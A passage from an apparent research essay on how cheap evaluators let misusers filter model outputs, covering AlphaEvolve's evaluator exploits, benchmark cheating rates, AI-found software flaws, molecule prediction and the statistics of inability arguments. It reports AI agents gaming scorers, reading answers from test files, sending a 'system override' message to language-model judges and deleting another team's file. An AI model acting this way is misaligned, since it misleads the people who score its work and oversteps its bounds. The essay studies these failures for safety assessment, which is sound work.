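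Language models also tend to copy exploits they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Vaid did not test an evolutionary search, but the shared record resembles the earlier programs in a search prompt. Giving an exploit a low score may therefore not stop a model from copying it if the model can still see it.

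### How AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluators

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Variation and selection are enough to produce this behavior without any intent to cheat.

A common evaluator error is to check a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. For example, a problem may require a function to stay positive over a whole interval, while the evaluator samples it at 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass. Such functions are rare among ordinary guesses, but if the dips improve the score, selection will favour them.

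The first problem the four mathematicians tried had a similar weakness. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimates inaccurate and earned an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the quantity cannot exceed 0.411, so anyone could recognise a higher score as false, but few practical problems have a proven limit.

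Tao's (2025) blog post *math discovery at scale* describes an exploit in a geometry problem. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances as rounded numbers, so the first evaluator counted distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the distances between them counted as equal. The published version of the evaluator divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together makes the score much worse. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

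An evaluator that contains a language model can score a correct solution too low and give full marks to a wrong one. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, some of whom may lie, about which door hides $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings. Within minutes the search found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules, but it scored only $83 because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. The search then tried other wordings and reached $110 with a message telling the guards that a "system override" required them to tell the truth. That program would fail against a guard who really did always lie.

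Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve customers, lists three risks:

| Risk | How it arises | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The search improves one part of a combined score and neglects the rest | That part is the easiest to raise | Lower its weight, which may take two or three trial runs |
| The search ignores a rule | Breaking the rule gains more than the penalty costs | Raise the penalty substantially, and tell the model that such solutions are invalid |
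| A candidate triggers a false high score | Rounding errors in unusual cases, or leaked test data | Fix the random seeds, and test the winners on new data |

An output can break a rule or neglect part of the score even when the evaluator's code has no bugs. If breaking a rule gains ten points and the penalty is three, the evaluator is correctly computing a score that its author should have defined differently.

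### Exploits in simulated physics

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the researchers who saw it. Many concern agents that learned by trial and error in a simulator, without a language model. The same difficulty arises with these agents, because their training also favours whatever scores well.

In one project, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. At first the playground had no edge, and the hiders won every game by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it. Both teams later learned tricks that would be impossible with real boxes and walls. The seekers stood on a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground.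 The hiders pushed ramps out through the playground's walls by hitting a corner at the right angle.

Another team studied how a simulated humanoid robot could move, and sorted its gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed values near zero were impossible. They then removed a rule that ended a trial when the robot's body dropped too low. The robot fell over at once and learned to glide on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The rule was meant to save computing time and make learning easier, but it had also excluded this solution.

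Dharna and colleagues advise distrusting a newly designed objective even after extensive testing. They chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of system but not how often they occur.

### Do current models still exploit tests?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами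 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

These Gray Swan figures cover both agents that fool a scorer and agents that cross a boundary they should respect, such as one that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a search of a thousand candidates would contain about eight that exploited the evaluator, and selection would favour them over legitimate candidates with lower scores. The rate in any particular search could be much higher or lower, depending on how easy the evaluator is to exploit.

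Tests of hacking ability have the same problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute had another language model review the runs for cheating, and treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of their passes came from cheating. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

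Some of these models searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the answers from the test's own files. A published solution may work just as well on a real target, but an answer from the test's files is useless outside the test. A score that counts answers from those files therefore overstates what the model can do for a misuser.

### What the remedies cost

Tao warns that designing an evaluator that AlphaEvolve can't exploit takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort". One remedy is exact arithmetic, which uses whole numbers and fractions instead of rounded decimals. Tao and three colleagues compared two evaluators for a problem in Fourier analysis. The faster one used rounded numbers and let some false results through, while the other used fractions and was slower but more reliable.

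Making the check exact can also limit what the search can find. In a problem about how often a set of points and lines can meet, rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a line goes through a point or just misses it. The mathematicians therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact, but the search could never find arrangements of points and lines that cannot be drawn that way.

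Another remedy is to score each candidate by its worst case. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions, so a sofa might fit at every listed position and still cut through the wall between them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this method proved that AlphaEvolve's best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81. The team estimates its true volume at 1.84, and that of the better of two earlier designs at 1.77. The worst-case score therefore left out almost half of the estimated improvement, but it was still higher than the estimate for the earlier design. The method also took more programming, because standard geometry software was too slow and built up errors over thousands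 of steps.

Testing a program on new cases can reveal that it works only on the cases used to score it. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the evaluator scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. One program found the best tiling for all of these but was unreliable for other sizes. Running a finished program on extra sizes is easy, but the user has to think of the cases that matter. If they use the results to change the search, they need new cases for the next test.

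Google Cloud also suggests some routine precautions. The user can hide the scoring code from the model, run each program twice to check that the results match, and be suspicious of any program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer. These precautions need some programming skill but little computing time.

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee and is often the hardest to obtain. For example, every step of an AlphaProof argument had to rely on mathematics already in Lean's library. A proof checker also can't verify that the formal statement captures what the user wanted.

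### Passing a simulator and working in reality

None of these remedies can make up for a simulator that describes the world wrongly. Exact arithmetic ensures that the computer solves the simulator's equations correctly, but the equations may leave out something important.

Suppose a bridge simulator accounts for the weight of traffic but not for wind. A search for the lightest bridge will remove any stiffness needed only to resist wind, and the resulting bridge may collapse in a storm. Engineers add that stiffness out of habit, so the simulator may have been very accurate for bridges designed by people. Accuracy on familiar designs is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is right about the unusual designs a search produces.

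A misuser with a merely plausible simulator could spend a lot of money on candidates that pass the simulation but fail in reality. This is a serious objection to the idea that anyone with a simulator can make an unreliable model reliable. A developer assessing misuse should therefore ask how well the available simulators predict real test results, not just whether they exist.

Some simulators are good enough, such as the one used for Google's data centres. But its task was easier than the bridge simulator's, because it only had to compare ways of ranking machines that were already suitable.

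An imperfect evaluator can still be good enough if a slower, more accurate check follows it. When AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one, the evaluator used rounded numbers and could show only that any overlaps were extremely small. A separate mathematical argument then proved that a nearby arrangement has no overlaps. For polynomials that had to meet a condition at every point of a circle, the team tested relatively few points during the search and checked the finished results at more points.

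The slow check helps less when the candidates share the same flaw. Suppose the winner of a search has a 30% chance of working in reality, and the user can run ten real tests. If all ten candidates come from one search and rely on the same feature of the simulator, they will probably work or fail together, so the chance that at least one works stays near 30%. If they come from ten separate searches and fail independently, that chance is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. In practice the searches would share a simulator and often a model, so the chance would lie somewhere in between.

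A failed test can also help the user correct the simulator, much as the hide-and-seek researchers closed off the playground after the hiders ran away. Each correction requires at least one real test and another search, and the next search may find a new flaw. A slow check can't recover good candidates that the fast one rejected. In the logic puzzle, a user who tested only the top-scoring program would have tested the false override and missed the correct strategy, which scored $83.

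## In which fields would a misuser have a cheap evaluator?

Software comes closest to the conditions FunSearch had. Anyone who has a program's code can copy it, test candidates in private, and often learn within minutes whether they work. In chemistry and biology, a computer can predict in moments how a molecule will behave, but only a physical experiment can confirm the prediction, and that takes skill, materials and time.

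The fields differ in how fast a check is and whether it gives a graded score, two of the properties on Jason Wei's list. They also differ in how much a check costs and in its *fidelity*, meaning how reliably a candidate that passes works in the real world. With misuse, the consequences of a failed attempt for the person making it also matter. A failed attack on a bank may lead to a police investigation, rather than just some wasted computing time as with a failed cap set program.

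### Programs that anyone can run

Blockchains offer an unusually good evaluator. A blockchain is a public ledger shared by many computers, and a *smart contract* is a program on it that holds and moves money. The code and balances are public, so researchers can make a private copy of the whole system. In a study published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents look for flaws in 2,849 contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The researchers ran all the tests in simulators, so no real money was involved.

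The test checked whether the agent's simulated money had grown by more than a small threshold. If it had, the agent had produced a working *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. This check needs no human judgement, and it gives a graded score because some exploits take more money than others.

One pass over all the contracts with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two new flaws worth a total of $3,694 in the simulation. The success rate was about one in 1,400, so GPT-5 would have scored zero about 93% of the time in a test on 100 of these contracts. Yet each flaw cost an average of $1,738 to find and yielded $1,847, a profit of $109.

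That profit is small and doesn't account for the work of building the system. The low success rate is also weak evidence of the model's ability, because most of the contracts probably had no profitable flaw to find. A real attacker independently used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000, four days after the agent discovered it.

The models in the study are now old. Given eight tries each, ten models together exploited about half of a separate set of 405 contracts with known flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a later statement that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, exploited every flaw tested.

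In most software, finding a flaw doesn't produce a payout that confirms it. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) describes an experiment in which an expert evaluated the model's reports by reading them. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing a flaw he had already found by hand, and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (These figures add up to 102.) About 22% of the reports that claimed a flaw were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

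Heelan then gave o3 almost four times as much code, and it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But while reading the other reports, he found one that described a similar flaw he hadn't known about. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

At that ratio, checking reports can easily take more work than generating them. If an expert needs ten minutes for each report, reading 50 of them takes more than eight hours. Heelan knew this code well, and a novice would have struggled to tell the one good report from the rest. Even Heelan was unsure he would have read every report carefully enough to benefit from the best ones.

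Heelan told a sceptical reader that with some way to verify solutions, "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense". A working exploit can verify a report of a flaw, because it shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at writing exploits. A strong model can therefore help build the evaluator for its own reports, while a user with a weaker model has to check the reports by reading them.

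AI-written exploits are of little use to someone who can't test them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups between January and mid-August 2026. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that fake AI-generated exploits are now common for flaws that attract a lot of attention. VulnCheck's researchers run exploits on targets they have built. Someone without such a target can't easily tell whether a downloaded exploit works.

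### A private copy and a live target

An attacker with a private copy can fail as often as they like without being seen, while a failed attempt on a live system can alert the defenders. The attacker may also not learn why that attempt failed, since the defenders have no reason to explain.

Most tests of AI hacking ability resemble the private copy. The UK's AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *That Mythos moment*, an article from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the model finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, with no people monitoring it. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* also notes that the simulations had minimal security monitoring.

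A simple model shows how much monitoring can matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure alerts the defenders with probability *d*, which ends the operation. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + d(1 − p))

This is the same formula as the one for the share of accepted candidates that are correct, with detection in place of false acceptance. If *d* is 10%, an attacker with a success rate of 30% gets in about 81% of the time, but one with a success rate of 1% gets in only about 9%. On a private copy *d* is zero, so both attackers succeed eventually. A low success rate therefore limits an attacker when every try happens on a monitored system.

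The limit is much weaker if the attacker can test candidates on a copy of the system. They can then take a single finished exploit to the live system, where its chance of working depends on how closely the copy matched. For widely used software, the copy can be nearly exact. A company's internal network is harder to copy, because an outsider doesn't know how its machines are set up or what its defenders monitor. Even a copy of a blockchain goes out of date as people move their money.

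### Flaws found and flaws exploited in 2026

If software has such good evaluators, stronger models should have helped people find many more flaws, and they have. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published flaws for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching.

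The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck, so twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited ones. Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes an analysis by Cisco's security researchers, who found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose by 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

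None of these counts measures how much AI helps attackers. Most newly published flaws come from people who look for flaws to report, so the total mainly reflects their work. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and would gain nothing by exploiting the other thousands. Some attacks also go unnoticed. The share exploited could therefore stay low even if AI made each attacker much more effective.

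Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers making faster use of flaws that are already public, rather than to a surge in unknown ones. This fits the earlier finding that AlphaEvolve did much better when it had the information that a better answer existed. A person working on a published flaw knows there is something to find and doesn't risk searching code that has no flaws.

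Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview assesses building exploits and finding flaws separately. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI had no test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at real discoveries. Serious flaws reported at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

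That increase could have come from spending. Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, and had offered up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

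For defenders, checking and fixing flaws is now the slow part. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that its models find. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or about one in six. They judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, with about 6,000 reviewed, so the list grew by thousands while the firms reviewed a few hundred.

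Fixes are slower still. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) uses these figures. Anthropic reported 629 patched flaws for the same date. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

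The 94.2% isn't comparable to the 22% in Heelan's experiment, because Heelan counted every report, while Anthropic's reviewers had seen only a sixth of the candidates and gave priority to serious ones. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the 94.2% accounts for duplicates and withdrawn reports. It also notes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. Even so, the best models no longer seem to be mostly wrong on much of this work.

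The backlog would not slow a misuser in the same way. Defenders have to confirm each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade people to install it. A misuser needs only one of the candidates, and a machine can check whether an exploit works. But defenders usually have better access to their own systems than an outsider does. So far, defenders seem to have gained more from AI. In July, a VulnCheck researcher quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) said that AI was helping people research flaws more than exploit them.

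### Predictions about molecules

Chemistry and biology also have fast evaluators. Researchers have trained programs to predict a molecule's properties from its structure, and these can score thousands of candidates in the time a chemist needs to test one. Like FunSearch's evaluator, they give graded scores and waste almost nothing on a failed candidate, but their scores are much less accurate.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 report by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes the best-known case of possible misuse. As an exercise, researchers at a drug-discovery company used their software to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. The generator was a specialised model for molecules, not a language model, but an evaluator scored its outputs, as in FunSearch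 and AlphaEvolve.

The researchers made none of the molecules, so 40,000 is only the number that a predictor accepted. It doesn't show how many would be toxic or whether anyone could produce them. Some were known toxic compounds, which is evidence that the predictor's scores had some relation to real toxicity. But a list of known compounds gives a misuser little that the published literature doesn't. Any uplift would come from the unfamiliar molecules, and the predictor, like the bridge simulator, is least reliable on unfamiliar cases.

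Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues make the same distinction between computed and confirmed results in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They list kinds of dangerous research and give an example of how AI might contribute to each. Only one of their examples had been fully achieved and scientifically validated, and researchers had explored the design of more toxic molecules only on computers. Prediction is hard, they explain, because biological systems are complex and because data on what biological parts do is scarcer than data on their sequences and structures. That complexity is why researchers have long relied on trial and error.

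Specialised biological software usually needs an expert to run it, and a language model might take over that role. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested seven models on this. Six of the seven scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about which program performs a given function. When the questions described a realistic design problem, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%.

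The RAND team then had agents operate two programs, with ten attempts at each version of a task. One task was to reproduce a number the team already knew. Many of the models that tried it succeeded often but not always, and a single mistake frequently spoiled an otherwise sensible attempt. Lee and colleagues think a person who followed the work and asked questions could have caught many of these mistakes. The team could hardly assess some of the strongest models on the more sensitive tasks, because the models or their content filters refused.

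On the other task, the agents produced new designs, which the team checked for basic properties such as a suitable length. An agent that used the software properly could pass even if its design wouldn't work. Lee and colleagues did not physically make or test the designs, and they warn against inferring that any would work. The study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it doesn't measure uplift.

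Lee and colleagues note that an agent with a good system for filtering designs would not need a perfect program to generate them, and would need less laboratory testing.

### Physical experiments

Work on harmless materials illustrates how slow physical checks are, even with robots. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory that mixed and heated powders, then identified the products with X-rays. It tried about 350 recipes in 17 days of continuous work, or roughly 20 a day. FunSearch scored about a million programs a day in its search for the full I(15,10), around 50,000 times as many.

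At 20 checks a day, a generator that succeeds 1% of the time produces one success every five days on average. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the average wait is 500 days. A program that takes 30 seconds per check would get through 10,000 candidates in less than four days on a single processor. The same low success rate can therefore be a minor delay in one field and a serious obstacle in another.

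A physical evaluator tests the real substance, but it can also be wrong, because someone still has to interpret the measurements. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the laboratory's results. They argued that its automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and concluded that the laboratory had not made any new materials.

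Laboratories can speed up by running many experiments at once. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. But the model could learn from the results only between rounds, whereas a FunSearch island can use a new program's score as soon as the evaluator returns it. Running experiments in parallel therefore helps someone who only needs to filter guesses more than someone who needs each improvement to build on the previous one.

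Few misusers would have equipment like this. Some laboratories rent out automated machines, but their staff may see what a customer is doing. Someone who works alone has to buy materials and learn to handle them, and a mistake can injure that person or attract attention. Some harms also can't be fully tested in private, because the final test would cause the harm, so the person can check only the earlier stages.

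Skill is another obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models remove it. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, with one group allowed to use language models and the other only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

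The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. Participants with a model did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, having a model made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. The trial does show that good advice from a model did not make novices reliable at lab work. A novice who fails an experiment may not know whether the plan or their own technique was wrong, so a failure is a much less useful signal than a program's score.

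### The fields side by side

The table compares these evaluators. The entries are rough because checks vary widely within each field. Costs are per check unless otherwise noted.

| Field and evaluator | Speed | Cost | Fidelity | Graded feedback | Result of a failed try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: scoring a cap set program | Seconds | Well under a cent | Exact | Yes | Lost computing time |
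| Blockchain programs: a simulated copy | Minutes | About $1, including the model | High while the copy matches the real system | Yes, the amount gained | Lost computing time |
| Other software: a private copy | Often seconds or minutes, once someone has built it | Usually low | High if the version and setup match | Sometimes | Lost computing time |
| Other software: an expert reading reports | Minutes to hours | The expert's time | Depends on the expert | Yes, but rough | Lost working time |
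| Software: a live, monitored system | Often fast | Low in money, high in risk | Exact for that system | Little | Possible detection and the end of the operation |
| Chemistry and biology: a computed prediction | Seconds or minutes | Very low | Uncertain, especially for unfamiliar candidates | Yes | Lost computing time |
| Chemistry and biology: a physical experiment | Hours to weeks | High | High for what it measures, if done well | Often | Lost time and materials, possible injury or detection |

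## What must an inability argument show when users can test outputs?

How well a misuser can check a model's outputs varies greatly between fields. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to enable some harm therefore needs to specify who the misuser is, what they can test and how much they can spend, as well as how often the model is right. Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks can include all of these details. It breaks the claim of inability into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test.

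### From a low score to a claim of safety

Their worked example has four parts:

1. The risk model names an actor, a kind of attack and a target. In the example, someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. The proxy task is a safe exercise that calls for similar skills. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.
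3. The evaluation setup is the way testers run the model on those challenges. The model can work alone, get some guidance from a person or assist people in an experiment.
4. The result is a score, which testers compare with a threshold. Here the threshold is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of experience.

If the score is low enough, the developer infers that the model cannot do the proxy task well, and therefore cannot raise the data analyst to the level of an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues first apply the test to the easiest ways of causing harm. If the model can't help even with those, they think it is unlikely to pose a serious risk elsewhere.

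A *defeater* is a stated way in which one of these steps could fail. For example, commercial pressure might lead a developer to choose challenges that the model does badly on, or an attacker might have found a better way to use the model and kept it secret. Listing the defeaters lets a reviewer check whether the developer has answered each one.

Filtered uplift is a defeater for the inference from a low score to the claim that the model cannot do the proxy task. A model that scores 5% with one try per challenge may have a 5% chance of solving each challenge, in which case 50 tries at each would solve about 92% of them. The developer can't rule this out without repeating the challenges.

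Output testing can also make results on a proxy task a poor guide to the real attack. A capture-the-flag challenge has a built-in evaluator, because a submitted string is either right or wrong. Repeated tries at the challenge will overstate what a misuser could do if the real task has no such check, and may understate it if the real task has a better one, such as a score for partial progress. A good proxy task therefore needs to have an evaluator similar to the real task's and require similar skills.

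Goemans and colleagues use the term *prosaic underelicitation* for cases where testers get less out of a model than the misuser could foreseeably get. The remedies they discuss include better prompts, tools, software that lets the model act as an agent, and further training. Testing should also include repeated attempts with an evaluator, and testers can use the budgets in the template to decide how many. The data analyst has up to $1,000 and several weeks, a moderately resourced state has $1 million to $10 million, and the best-resourced states have up to $1 billion. At $1 per attempt, the data analyst can make up to a thousand attempts.

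Goemans and colleagues also suggest setting a conservative threshold, so that a model that performs somewhat better in real use than in testing would still not be dangerous. But a threshold that looks very conservative may not be conservative enough when someone can make a thousand attempts and check each one. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, that person has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

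### What a test with no successes proves

The strongest result a developer can report is that the model never succeeded. Suppose the testers made *n* independent tries at a task and all failed. If the model's success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If *p* were above this bound, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

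The bound on *p* also gives a bound on cost. If each try costs *a*, the expected cost per success is a/p, which must be more than about a × n / 3. Since a × n is what the testers spent, they can rule out only costs below about a third of their own spending. A hundred failures at $1 each bound the success rate at just under 3%, which rules out costs per success below about $34. To rule out costs below $10,000, the testers must spend about $30,000, whether on 30,000 failures at $1 each or 750 at $40 each.

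A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the chance that a misuser with a given budget will succeed. If the testers spent *R* times the misuser's budget at the same price per try and saw only failures, the misuser's chance of at least one success could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

| Testers' spending, as a multiple of the misuser's budget | Highest chance of success that the failures leave open |
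|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Testers who only match the misuser's budget therefore prove very little. To show that the data analyst with $1,000 has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at one task, they would have to spend about $59,000 without a single success. For a state with $10 million, they would have to spend $590 million to meet the same standard. These percentages are upper limits, and the true chance may well be zero, but testers can't show that from failures alone.

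An inability argument is much easier to support when the misuser's checks are expensive. A person with $1,000 who has to pay $500 for each physical experiment can test only two candidates. To show that two tries have at most a 5% chance of success, the testers need about 117 failures. They may not need to run experiments, because experts who already know a correct answer can often reject a wrong one by reading it. If the misuser can instead test a thousand candidates at $1 each, the testers need more than 58,000 failures to meet the same standard.

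How the testers spread their tries also matters. If a model fails the same challenge a hundred times, they can put an upper limit on its success rate at that challenge. When the hundred failures come from different challenges tried once each, the limit applies only to the average over challenges of that kind, so the model might still solve up to 3% of them every time. That would be enough for an attacker who has many possible targets and doesn't care which one works.

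All of these bounds assume that the misuser runs the model the same way as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, consider this the basic weakness of such tests. They argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, however often it fails, because someone may find a better way to use it. They cite a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a set of test programs. When Google researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

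That objection rules out a proof that holds for every possible user. A developer can still make a narrower argument about a particular kind of misuser, provided the testers are at least as good as that person at getting results from the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Testers can have advantages over outsiders, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose most of that advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it.

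### A test that includes the evaluator

A more informative test would reproduce the misuser's whole search. Testers would give the model an evaluator as good as a realistic misuser's, with the same kinds of errors. They would also need to check the finished results with a more accurate method, hidden from the model, because a search can exploit flaws in the first evaluator.

Testers should count complete searches, each run with the misuser's full budget, because separate searches are independent but attempts within a search are not. If 59 such searches all fail, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that a misuser's search has at most about a 5% chance of success. If one of the 59 succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 8%. Testers should also report how many searches succeed at several smaller budgets, so that others can apply the results to different misusers.

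To find out what the model adds, the testers also need the comparison group described earlier, which has the same evaluator and any conventional solver or older free model that a misuser could get.

Tests should also vary the users' skill. Experts in the problem at hand got much better results from AlphaEvolve, and expertise may help misusers in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which conditions to change, including how familiar people are with the model, how much computing it uses per answer, what software surrounds it and whether people can learn from repeated use. A test on novices alone can't support a claim about experts, who may need only a few good candidates.

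An inability argument can connect the test to the amount of harm through the money a misuser would spend. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make this connection through time, for safeguards that slow a misuser down. They estimate how the chance of success rises with the time a person spends and how much time different people would be willing to spend, then combine the two to get the expected harm with and without the model. The same method works with money in place of time.

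Suppose 100 people want to cause some harm and all have a working evaluator. A success costs $100,000 on average without the model and $10,000 with it. A person with budget B has a chance of about 1 − e^(−B/C) of succeeding at least once, where C is the average cost of a success.

| Budget | Number of people | Expected successes without the model | Expected successes with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
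| $1,000 | 90 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| $10,000 | 9 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| All | 100 | 2.4 | 15.3 |

More than half of the increase comes from the people with the smallest budgets, although each of them has less than a 10% chance of success even with the model. The developer therefore needs to estimate how many people might try, as well as show that a typical misuser would probably fail.

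### What official guidance asks for

Some official guidance already distinguishes tasks that allow many attempts from tasks that don't. In the computer security appendix of its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, notes that a model can sometimes attempt a task many times, for instance against a target on the user's own machine. In other cases, such as a closely monitored remote system, it needs high accuracy on every attempt. The institute advises developers to consider which situation applies when they decide what level of performance would be dangerous.

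It also recommends that testers get the best performance they can from the model and allow for any gap between their own resources and a misuser's. The table of budgets above gives one way to measure that gap.

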